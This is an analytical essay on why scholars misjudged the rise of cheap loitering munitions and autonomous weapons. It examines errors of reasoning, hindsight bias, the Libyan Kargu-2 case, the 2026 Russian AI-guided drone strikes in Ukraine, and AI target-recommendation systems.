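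## Which errors of reasoning explain the miss?

Slow budgets and safe skies do little to explain why scholars' forecasts were wrong. The scholars' published arguments show how they got from mostly sound premises to expectations that failed. Five mistakes in reasoning may explain the failure. Each of these criticisms can be disputed, and two of the scholars have made one of the criticisms themselves.

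### "Drone" meant the Predator

Forecasters usually reason from a reference class, the group of past cases they think resemble the one in question. In the drone debate that group was mostly the American Predator and Reaper. In *The Diplomat*, the Gillis criticised Russia's drones because they could hit only stationary targets, whereas the Predator had been able to hit moving ones since 2001. Writers on the other side started from the same aircraft. In *The New Killer Drones* (2015), Mayer introduced combat drones through the examples of the Predator and the Reaper, and Calcara and colleagues list the article among those claiming that drones could penetrate modern air defences. Anyone who starts from the Reaper will expect drones to be few, expensive to lose and dependent on runways and satellites.

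The market was more varied. *Killing Me Softly*, a 2020 survey by MacDonald and Howell, sorted more than 250 platforms and listed small tactical drones as the most common type. Every uncrewed combat aircraft project was still in development. Many drones were in the Reaper's class, so the Reaper was a reasonable example, but it represented only part of what an army could buy.

The sceptics knew about smaller drones, but Horowitz and colleagues treated explosive ones as a weapon for militants and swarms as a future possibility. Those categories left out the cheap one-way drone that a regular army could already buy in quantity. The Gillis are harder to fault for this omission, because they included loitering munitions in their 2016 study and still got the forecast wrong.

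Analysts kept this habit after the first wars that tested it. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, again considered only large armed drones. They left out "mini- and microdrones" because short range and small payloads limited these to tactical effects at most. That is a fair reason to exclude quadcopters, although thousands of tactical effects can add up to a strategic one, but it doesn't cover the Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms and can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. The article came out in December 2022, a few months after Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukrainian cities.

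### A weapon judged alone

In their 2016 essay, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that current drones "cannot operate effectively in hostile airspace". That holds for a drone that flies alone towards a working radar, but an army can jam the radar, trick its crew or destroy it first.

Calcara and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier sceptics had "considered drones in isolation". Two of the five authors, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, had been among those sceptics.

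Their study gives an example from Syria, where Turkish forces fought the Syrian army around Idlib, near the Turkish border, between December 2019 and March 2020. The Turks located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones and blinded Russian-made air defences with the KORAL jammer. About twenty TB2 and Anka-S drones then attacked the targets or passed their coordinates to the artillery. When the Syrians and their allies switched from phones to paper messages, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage. Syrian crews with Russian short-range systems also shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days. The drones had not changed, so nobody could have predicted both results from their specifications.

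Analysts had the information they needed to consider how drones might be combined with other weapons. Soldiers in the First World War commonly feared enemy aircraft that guided shells, and Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) opened a report with a German soldier's description of one at Verdun in 1916. The report, published six months before the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, covered drones that mark targets with lasers for other aircraft, correct artillery fire, relay communications and carry out electronic attacks.

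The Gillis built their theory around support, by which they meant the satellites, command centres, doctrine and experience that an army needs to operate a drone. They expected simple countermeasures to defeat even well-supported drones, and did not consider that the attacker might use other weapons against those countermeasures. In The Diplomat they asked why anyone worried about a few poor drones in Iraq or Nigeria when both countries already had tanks, attack helicopters and combat aircraft. They were treating the drone as a rival to the tank, although a poor drone can make a tank or a gun more dangerous by finding its targets.

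### Price, numbers and skill held fixed

The Gillis were comparing weapons as they stood in 2016 when they claimed that mortars and car bombs were much more cost-effective than drones. Forecasting also requires estimating how the weapons' relative cost-effectiveness will change.

The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its chance of hitting. If a drone costs $20,000 and one in ten hits its target, each hit costs $200,000. Making the drone so fast or stealthy that it never misses would cut the cost per hit to $20,000, while building it for $500 with the same hit rate would cut it to $5,000. Better survival can reduce the cost per hit at most tenfold here, but a lower price can reduce it further. Two of the three developments that Horowitz and colleagues thought might change their forecast, stealth and speed, are ways to survive. They mentioned that drones were relatively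 cheap but did not ask what would happen if the price fell much further.

The same assumption appears in a 2022 argument by Calcara and colleagues, who asked why the Syrian government had relied on ballistic missiles and more than 80,000 barrel bombs if drones were so cheap, easy to use and effective. The question was fair for Syria between 2012 and 2021, but the answer could not show what armies would do once factories were making drones by the million.

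The forecasts about skill were more accurate. The Gillis pointed out that Russian pilots had performed poorly against ground targets in Syria despite decades of training, and saw little reason to expect Russia to "quickly fare any better" with drones. Even after American crews had flown drones for millions of hours, human error still caused about 40 percent of their mishaps. Six years later Russia was importing drones from Iran, and it set up Rubicon only in 2024, so learning did take time, as the Gillis had predicted. But they also expected it to get ever harder for other countries to catch up, which was wrong partly because cheap drones do not require most of what American crews had to learn.

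The Gillis expected defences against drones to improve, which would make good drones harder to build, but they assumed that the attacker's prices would stay the same. Calcara and colleagues found the reverse mistake among drone enthusiasts, who expected drones to improve but overlooked that advances in sensors and computing would improve air defences too.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work suggests a simple remedy, which is to extrapolate from past trends. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. No field's experts clearly outperformed crude rules that extrapolated from the past. Analysts could have extended the fall in the price of small drones by ten years without any theory of war. Tetlock's questions mostly concerned politics and economics, though, and a price trend alone would not have shown how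 armies would use the drones.

### Blaming the defender

Wherever drones did well, Calcara and colleagues found a weakness on the losing side, such as missing or jammed air defences in Libya, inexperienced crews in Syria and obsolete equipment in Nagorno-Karabakh. Each explanation is plausible, and attacks often do succeed because the defender is weak, but it is hard to tell a good explanation from an excuse.

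A weakness that anyone could have observed before the battle is strong evidence. Armenia's largest missile system, the S-300, had one. The Soviet Union brought the original S-300P into service in 1978, and by 2020 most countries except Armenia, Belarus and Ukraine had replaced it with newer systems. An explanation also gains support when the defenders change one thing and the results change with it, as happened when the Syrians gave up their phones. The strongest support comes when the theory correctly predicts the next case. In an article published in spring 2022, Calcara and colleagues warned that drones alone could not make up for conventional inferiority. The TB2's decline in Ukraine by that summer fits what the theory predicts for large drones facing strong defences.

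The same explanation makes a theory impossible to refute when its conditions are so demanding that every loser fails one of them. For Calcara and colleagues, a capable defence needs several kinds of radar in a shared network, missiles for every height, protection against new jamming methods, secure communications and skilled crews who know when to hide. Few armies have all of that, so a weapon that fails only against such a defence will succeed in many wars, and a forecaster should say so. Calcara and colleagues called their evidence "not definitive" but doubted that new evidence would challenge their conclusions.

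Tetlock heard similar explanations from experts whose predictions had failed. Some said that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, and others that they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. Experts who organised the world around one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", were more inclined to defend themselves this way. They also predicted less accurately than the "foxes", who drew on many small ideas. Drone enthusiasts use a similar defence when they admit that present drones cannot beat modern air defences but say that the next generation will. The hedgehog label does not neatly separate enthusiasts from sceptics. Hammes had one big idea, that small, smart and numerous weapons would beat a few complex ones, and was closer to the truth than most.

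### "Not decisive" and "not important"

Horowitz and colleagues asked whether drones would be "winning weapons", and their essay gave nuclear weapons as its example of a game-changing innovation. Hardly any weapon meets that standard. The essay also quotes Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, who said that calling the campaign against al-Qaeda a "drone program" was like calling the First World War a "machine gun program". Panetta meant that how people use a weapon matters more than the technology. The machine gun did not decide that war by itself, but an army that had dismissed it for this reason would have suffered terribly.

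An army needs to know what a weapon will do to its soldiers and vehicles so that it can plan for the losses, even if infantry decides the war. Calcara and colleagues attribute the destruction of about a third of Armenia's tanks to its failure to protect them from attacks of this kind.

Not all the sceptics confused the two ideas. Calcara and colleagues wrote that their findings did "not mean that drones were unimportant", and called drones a significant force multiplier when an army used them with artillery and jammers. Horowitz and colleagues expected real effects in some settings. Both groups were also responding to very large claims. One historian had called drones the most significant development in weaponry, comparable to gunpowder, and two writers said that they would soon "help decide the fate of nations". Because the argument was about whether drones were revolutionary, the sceptics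 could win it without estimating how many tanks a small drone might destroy.

### How clear were the warnings?

Critics of the sceptics know how the wars turned out, and this can distort their judgement through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description of an event they were unlikely to know, such as Britain's 1814 war against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others were also told how the event had ended, and for three of every four of these groups the ending was false. All the students then estimated how likely each of four possible endings had been.

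In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that something happened rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34 to 57 percent. Reading an outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark about British officers learning caution after early defeats.

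Fischhoff then told 80 other students the endings and asked them to answer as if they did not know. The gap was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who had not been told the ending had answered. Those who knew the ending rated its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Critics now face a similar task when they judge a 2016 forecast, because they must imagine how the evidence looked to someone in 2016.

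FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. Across the wider research, the average effect is small.

In Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias, learning how an event ended roughly doubled, on average, the odds people gave to that ending. Suppose a careful analyst in 2016 had given cheap drones a 10 percent chance of dominating a European war within a decade. Doubling the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, would make that chance look like 18 percent in hindsight. The effect was larger for unlikely endings, and it could be stronger for a war that people have followed for years. Even so, a bias of this size would not make an unlikely outcome look like one that everyone should have predicted.

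The evidence at the time was mixed. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that before such an event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The drone attacks on Russia's bases in Syria fit that description. They now look like a preview of Ukraine, but Calcara and colleagues report that Russian defences in Syria disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020, so an observer at the time could reasonably have expected defences to prevail.

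Earlier promises about robots gave people another reason to be wary. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016) examined what had become of military robots publicised in 2009. They included machines from the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a huge modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled that year.

Some of the criticism holds without hindsight, because Hammes and Sayler published their warnings before the wars. With enough forecasters, somebody will usually be right by luck, and a reader in 2016 could not easily have known which enthusiasts to trust. But Hammes had given prices, payloads and production rates that a sceptic could have checked. Although the scale of the drone war in Ukraine was very hard to foresee, the falling price of small guided weapons was much easier to see.

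Critics who forget this difference may also become too sure of their own forecasts. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes an extreme case in which "a seemingly surprise-free past" leads to a future full of surprises. Someone who thinks the loitering munition was obvious will expect to recognise the next such weapon easily.

### Which errors mattered most?

The forecasters' mistakes differed, so comparing their forecasts gives a rough ranking of the errors. The Gillis included loitering munitions and considered small drones, but they did not allow for falling prices or large numbers, and their forecasts failed most clearly. A broader reference class was therefore not enough. Sayler and Hammes considered price and numbers, which led them to small drones, and their forecasts came closest. Assuming that price and numbers would stay fixed probably explains the largest part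 of the miss. The assumption about skill explains much less.

Using the wrong reference class ranks second among the errors. It mainly explains how Horowitz and colleagues could be right about the drones they studied but miss what armies would do with cheaper ones. The ranking of these two errors is uncertain because there are only a few authors to compare, and because someone who thinks only of Reapers has little reason to consider $500 drones.

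Judging the weapon alone ranks third. It explains much of the surprise in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, where jammers and decoys opened the way for drones that would otherwise have been easy targets. It explains less in Ukraine, where armies could tolerate losing most of their drones. Treating "not decisive" as "not important" ranks fourth, because it affected how readers understood the forecasts more than how analysts made them.

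Blaming the defender comes last because it was a response to wars fought after the 2016 forecasts. It did slow the correction. In spring 2022, Calcara and colleagues were still advising policymakers to be cautious about radical changes to their armed forces, a year before both armies in Ukraine were using large numbers of FPV drones.

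## How have forecasts about autonomous weapons fared?

While political scientists argued about the Predator, computer scientists and campaigners made forecasts about autonomous weapons. These forecasts are harder to score than those about loitering munitions, because a drone that picks its own target looks the same from the ground as one with a pilot. Most of the good evidence dates from the second half of 2026.

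### "Within years, not decades"

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers wrote in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released the letter. About 1,500 researchers signed it at first, and more than 34,000 people eventually did.

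The signatories also predicted what would follow, but without even the rough date they gave for their capability forecast. If any major military power pushed ahead, they thought a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Since the weapons needed no rare materials, every significant power would be able to mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". In time, terrorists and dictators would get them too.

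The accuracy of the letter's forecast depends on its definition of autonomous weapons. The definition covered armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit preset criteria, but excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots choose every target. Cheap attack drones became about as common as the signatories feared, but nearly all of them had human pilots.

Other campaigners went further. Soon afterwards, Scientific American's essay *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015) called for a treaty before the weapons threatened global security. In August 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies warned the United Nations in a letter that autonomous weapons would let wars unfold faster than people could comprehend. That November the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which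 swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film shows only existing technologies, combined and made smaller.

Nine years after the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, nobody has carried out a massacre like the one it depicts. Drones have killed and wounded people on an enormous scale in Ukraine, but human pilots chose most of the targets. The film was more accurate about components, since small cameras, cheap processors and image-recognition software were all on sale by 2017. It was much too early in showing them assembled into weapons that pick out individuals by their faces, and in showing those weapons used in large numbers.

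### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many newspapers reported in 2021 that the first autonomous killing might already have happened. The claim came from a report of 8 March 2021 by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya about the government offensive near Tripoli a year earlier. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by camera. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu explained in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that STM designed it, unlike the Harpy, to attack people.

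*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Rešlová), a teaching case on the website of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the panel's key paragraphs. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". The panel called this a "fire, forget and find" capability, which means that the weapon can guide itself once fired, according to the American public broadcaster KPBS (2021).

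Neither sentence confirms the headlines. The "or" in the first leaves open which kind of weapon hit the troops. The second describes how the drones were set up, and a drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have one.

According to one headline, the age of autonomous killer robots "may already be here". James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová also reprints, was more careful, noting that the panel had not said outright that unsupervised robots killed anyone. But he wrote that the panel had reported "significant casualties" among the retreating forces. In the reprinted text, that phrase follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence vehicles and seems to refer to them.

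Experts disagreed about the rest. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought it sensible to say that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had been. He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it harder to attribute casualties. STM later denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). But the company had advertised machine-learning software that could act against a "vehicle, person etc.", and it had commercial reasons for both the advertisement and the denial.

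The panel's findings support the view that Kargu-2s were probably in Libya and that someone had programmed them to work without a link to an operator, but they do not establish that one chose a target there. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) also noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone died. Kallenborn said such disputes are hard to settle because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is in control. Nobody can therefore date the first autonomous attack from video alone.

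### What terminal guidance does

Armies have mostly used a much narrower kind of autonomy than the 2015 signatories had in mind. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found references to AI in only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. Manufacturers advertised most of the 24 as needing an operator to authorise each strike.

Terminal guidance keeps that human choice. A pilot flies the drone by video until the target comes into view, then marks it on the screen. The software compares each new camera image with the marked one, works out where the object has moved, and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

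The link often fails during the final approach. Jammers usually sit on or beside whatever they protect, so interference grows as the drone gets closer. A diving drone also drops behind hills, trees or buildings that block its radio signal. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of autonomous Russian weapons, gives both problems as reasons for the technique. Without it, the pilot loses the picture shortly before impact and the drone will probably miss.

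Terminal guidance only works if the pilot can mark the target before the jamming starts. If the pilot can recognise a truck from 500 metres, a jammer with a range of 300 metres is too weak, because the software is already following the truck when the link drops. If the jammer reaches a kilometre, the pilot loses the picture before the truck is recognisable. The attacker then needs a fibre-optic cable, a radio that resists jamming, or software that can find the truck by itself. Stronger jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to let software choose targets as well as follow them.

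In a 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes at 10 to 20 percent without such software and 70 to 80 percent with it. Part of that gap may come from which crews get the better drones and which targets they attack, rather than from the software.

An army could doubt most of Bondar's figure and still have good reason to buy the software, because a small gain in accuracy would cover its cost. If an FPV drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. A small computer of the kind used to run the software costs about $100. If it raised the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit would cost $800. It would pay for itself even if it raised the rate only to 18 percent.

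American Tomahawk missiles were already comparing the ground below them with stored pictures in the 1980s. Molfar describes the equivalent unit on a Russian cruise missile, the Kh-101, as a box of about 20 kilograms built around an Intel processor from that era. A module called Susanin now does a similar job for Russian drones with a computer the size of a credit card. The technology has mainly become cheaper and lighter.

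### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Molfar argues that software and hardware already on sale allow a drone to find and attack targets in a given area without human control. Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing this in May 2026 over Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported many AI-controlled Molniya drones and warned that conventional detectors might miss them. Three days later, a Molniya exploded at a petrol station, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

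Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes the evidence The New York Times gathered from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the wrecks and pictures of the terrain on an unencrypted module. They said the code showed what kinds of objects the drone would recognise and attack.

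This evidence is far better than the Libyan report's, but the investigators were all on the Ukrainian side, and the wreckage the newspaper photographed came from two other drones. The antennas and radio silence show only that nobody was steering. A drone could also fly silently to a stored location without choosing a target, so the claim that this one chose its target depends on what the investigators found in the code.

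It is also debatable how much of the targeting the drone did itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed it to a specific place. On approach, its software probably looked for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The drone might even count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, since a lawyer could argue that a person had already selected the petrol station. The Harpy had a wider choice of targets in the 1990s, since it could attack any suitable radar in its area.

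The Molniya differs from the Harpy in how it recognises a target and where it was used. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, while the Molniya uses a camera, and a tank or vehicle seen on camera can easily belong to a civilian. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC said that armies used autonomous weapons mostly against military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. It warned that armies were interested in using them against more kinds of targets, in cities and with less supervision. The strike in Zaporizhzhia five years later closely matched that warning.

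Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August, nobody had reported deaths from them. Soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) said that people still make the decision to attack. Both statements can be true if the tests are small and most units still leave that decision to people.

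Fedorov also expects wars to become contests between AI-controlled drones, according to Данищук (2026) in *Роботизація фронту і впровадження ШІ*, but his forecast has no date. In September, McAuliffe (2026) judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by such drones had not yet arrived, but that one with hundreds to thousands of them was plausible "within the next few years".

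### The strike on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that they killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology, attributed the scattered damage partly to Ukrainian jamming. One system around the capital blocks satellite navigation, and another breaks the radio links pilots use to steer some Shaheds. A drone that has lost both normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out. Beskrestnov said Russia had used a different program that day, and that the drones were hitting essentially "anywhere" under their own guidance.

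His account fits either a drone whose software recognised something as a target, perhaps a building or a row of parked cars, and steered into it, or one that lost its signals and dived at whatever lay ahead. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Скуратов, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, cites Beskrestnov on both behaviours, describing drones that keep searching "while they have fuel" and an alternative program under which they strike anywhere.

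No person chose the final target in either case, but only the first drone selected one in the sense that most definitions require. The damage doesn't show which kind of drone struck, but examining the code, as in Zaporizhzhia, might. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the drones used on 2 December had an autonomous guidance system and separately that "some designs" can find, select and strike targets without an operator. There is therefore good evidence that these drones guided themselves, but weaker evidence that they chose what to hit.

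The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. He counted 60 to 65 jet drones sent against the city in daylight within 48 hours, and he argues that Russia compares the results with videos that residents post online. Daylight would help a camera-guided drone, which supports his view, but Russia may also want to terrorise people during working hours.

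The attack also shows a drawback of jamming. It can save a power station by stopping a drone from finding it, but the drone is still over a city with fuel and a warhead. Jamming does little against a weapon that needs no signal, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) considers decoys as another way to defeat camera guidance. Shooting the drone down still works. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in an interview on 6 December that his forces were stopping 80 percent of the jet drones (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). At that rate, about six of 29 would get through.

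### Did target recognition fail in combat?

Sceptics had good reasons to doubt that software could tell targets from bystanders. Kallenborn warned in 2021 that image recognition was "highly brittle", since researchers had fooled it by changing a single pixel, and that it might mistake a child for a soldier. He left open how often such mistakes would happen in practice. Nasu listed cases that would be difficult for any camera, including a fighter in civilian clothes, a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his land, and a wounded man who can no longer fight but cannot drop his weapon.

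The war in Ukraine has not settled how often the software is wrong. In the most common systems, a pilot does the hardest part by picking the target, and the software only has to follow it. The drones over Zaporizhzhia seem to have looked for objects such as fuel tanks, which are much easier to recognise than a man who is trying to surrender. If the investigators are right, the software found roughly what its makers had trained it to find, and better recognition would not have saved the three civilians who died, because the makers had chosen a petrol station as a target.

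Despite these doubts, armies did not wait for reliable software. Molfar argues that even a 25 percent error rate, which is an assumed figure, would not matter to an attacker with enough drones. If a $600 drone heads for the wrong object one time in four, each correctly aimed drone costs $800 instead of $600, which would not deter a general. In a city, the same error rate means that 25 of every 100 warheads go to the wrong place, but the attacker does not bear that harm.

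Nasu thought commanders could keep autonomous weapons lawful by using them only where they expected no civilians. That might have worked in the Libyan desert, but Russia tried out its drones over cities.

### Too early, too late or about right

The table scores the main forecasts as of early December 2026.

| Forecast | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015: weapons that select targets are feasible within years | Capability | About right |
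| Open letter, 2015: they will be cheap and found everywhere | Adoption | Too early for autonomous drones, right for piloted ones |
| Open letter, 2015: a major power that pushes ahead will start an arms race | Adoption | About right for Russia and Ukraine |
| Hammes, 2016: remotely piloted attack drones will come first | Capability | Right |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017: swarms of tiny drones will carry out mass killings | Effect | Too early |
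| Newspaper headlines, 2021: autonomous killing may have begun in Libya | Capability and use | Unproven, and probably too early |
| ICRC, 2021: armies will want to use these weapons in cities, with less supervision | Adoption | About right |
| The common view, as Bode and Watts described it in 2023, that the problem still lay ahead | Capability | Too late |
| McAuliffe, 2026: hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones on a battlefield within a few years | Adoption | Open |

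If the Harpy counts as autonomous, the letter's first claim was already true in 2015. If a weapon has to recognise targets by sight to count as autonomous, the Kargu-2's advertised software arrived about five years after the letter, and the Zaporizhzhia strike came 11 years after it. Eleven years is long for "years, not decades", but the letter claimed only that the weapons were feasible, and they were feasible before anyone documented their use.

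Some forecasts were too late because they treated autonomous weapons as a future problem. Bode and Watts objected to this view because armies had been adding automatic targeting to their weapons for decades. Someone who watches only for humanoid robots or swarms will miss these earlier stages.

None of these forecasters gave a probability either, so McAuliffe's "plausible" will be as hard to score as the drone sceptics' "unlikely".

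### Familiar errors

Both sides of this debate repeated some of the mistakes analysts made about loitering munitions. The most obvious was to picture an unrepresentative weapon. In 2016 "drone" mostly meant the Predator, and for campaigners "autonomous weapon" often meant a quadcopter that targets people by their appearance. The weapon Ukraine documented in 2026 was a simple fixed-wing aircraft with a hobbyist-grade computer, and its targets were probably fuel tanks.

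A second mistake is to misjudge which countries will develop such weapons first. The Gillis had underestimated Turkey, and a forecaster in 2024 could as easily have underestimated Russia, which was far behind the United States and China in advanced AI models and had lost many engineers to emigration. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow 2026) suggests that Russia may nevertheless have been first to use a drone that targets entirely by its own AI, because it invested in narrow military applications. A system that recognises a dozen kinds of object does not need an advanced language model. Calling Russia first is premature, though, given the Harpy and the unresolved case in Libya.

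The Gillis had also expected that Washington could restrain sales of such weapons by pressuring suppliers. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia, but resellers do. It costs a few hundred dollars and has many civilian uses, so export controls on it are much harder to enforce than they were for Israeli Harpys bound for China.

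The 2015 signatories avoided the drone sceptics' worst error by asking what would happen if the weapon were cheap and anyone could build it, and they were right about cost. But they wrongly expected autonomy and low cost to arrive together. Cheap drones came first, and an army with plenty of drones and pilots had less need of autonomy until jamming and a shortage of trained crews made it attractive.

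Enthusiasts expected autonomy to defeat air defences almost by itself. Autonomy gets a drone past jammers but doesn't protect it from interceptors or machine guns, which is why Drapatyi's 80 percent figure is possible.

Control of weapons has passed to software one step at a time, so people who debate whether fully autonomous weapons have arrived are wrong to look for a single date. Software took over navigation first, then tracking a marked target, then picking an object at a chosen site. Each step was small enough to look like an improvement to the previous weapon.

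### Software that proposes targets

Attention to drones can hide a larger change in how armies choose targets. Software now sorts through intercepted calls, drone video and other data and suggests targets to officers, who can hit them with any weapon. Under most definitions this software is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike.

In June 2025, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Swedish institute SIPRI found that a person takes the final decision but the software has already selected what that person sees, according to Molfar's summary of their work. Officers may trust the software's suggestion more than their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Speed makes this worse because more suggestions arrive in less time.

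An officer who spends half an hour checking each target can review 16 in an eight-hour shift. If software suggests 200, the officer has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a tenth of the suggestions are wrong and the officer catches half of those, ten wrong targets would still get through in one shift.

The best-known example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts.

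If the officers were right, and the error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 in just over 200 hours. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so neither 3,700 nor 37,000 is a count of deaths, but both are far larger than the number of people known to have been killed by autonomous drones.

Forecasters mostly missed systems in which an officer approves what a computer suggests. Neither the 2015 letter, which concerned weapons that fire without human intervention, nor the 2017 film, which showed drones, dealt with them. Even the wider definition of an autonomous weapon that CSIS has proposed would leave out systems that only recommend.

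Requiring human approval does not solve the problem by itself either. According to Molfar's summary, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that human control depends on the quality of the interface, the operator's training, the difficulty of the task and the time available. An operator with a clear picture and ten minutes to decide may control a strike better than an officer who has 20 seconds to press a button. A count of autonomous drones would include neither strike, and the officer's may be carried out with an ordinary bomb dropped from a piloted aircraft.

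## How should forecasts of military AI be made after this case?

Loitering munitions attract study because they surprised people, so studying them alone makes sceptics look less accurate than they are. Suppose analysts dismiss 20 new weapons and three of them turn out to matter. The analysts were right 17 times, but a researcher who studies only the three surprises will find only errors. Anyone forecasting military AI also needs to know how often promising weapons turn out not to matter.

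### Weapons that did not arrive

In the forecasts for 2020 that Kott and Perconti collected, Robert Scales foresaw swarms of loitering munitions but also expected a combat vehicle that would move just above the ground. Michael Vickers foresaw the same swarms and expected soldiers to wear armoured exoskeletons. No army has either the vehicle or the exoskeletons in service, so one good prediction is weak evidence that a forecaster's next one will be right.

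Other weapons worked but were never adopted. The United States spent about $5 billion on a laser carried in a Boeing 747 to shoot down ballistic missiles. The laser destroyed a missile in a test in 2010, but the Pentagon cancelled it the following year, partly because the aircraft would have had to fly dangerously close to enemy launch sites. The US Navy spent roughly $500 million on an electromagnetic gun and stopped work on it in 2021. An army that had correctly predicted that the laser could destroy a missile, and had planned around it, would still have wasted its money.

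Small drones had a large civilian market that kept lowering their price. The airborne laser and the electromagnetic gun had nothing comparable, which may explain part of the difference. But a civilian market is not enough to ensure military adoption. Michael O'Hanlon forecast vehicles powered by hydrogen fuel cells, and carmakers sell them, but armies have not adopted them in any numbers.

Kott and Perconti's collection mostly covers weapons that somebody expected and includes only a few that a forecaster dismissed. Nobody keeps a full list of dismissals, so nobody can calculate how often they are correct. A defence ministry could start such a list cheaply by recording each weapon its analysts reject, the reasons, and a date for checking the decision.

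### How AI resembles the cheap drone, and how it differs

AI for weapons has the features that the sceptics of 2016 underrated. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and the computers that run it are commercial parts, such as the Nvidia boards that investigators found in Russian drones. War creates demand for AI because jamming makes drones that can steer themselves more valuable. Kott and Perconti also cite a reason to expect some of this to be predictable. A review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found that about 80 percent of those on computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. The review suggests this was because steadily improving performance and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

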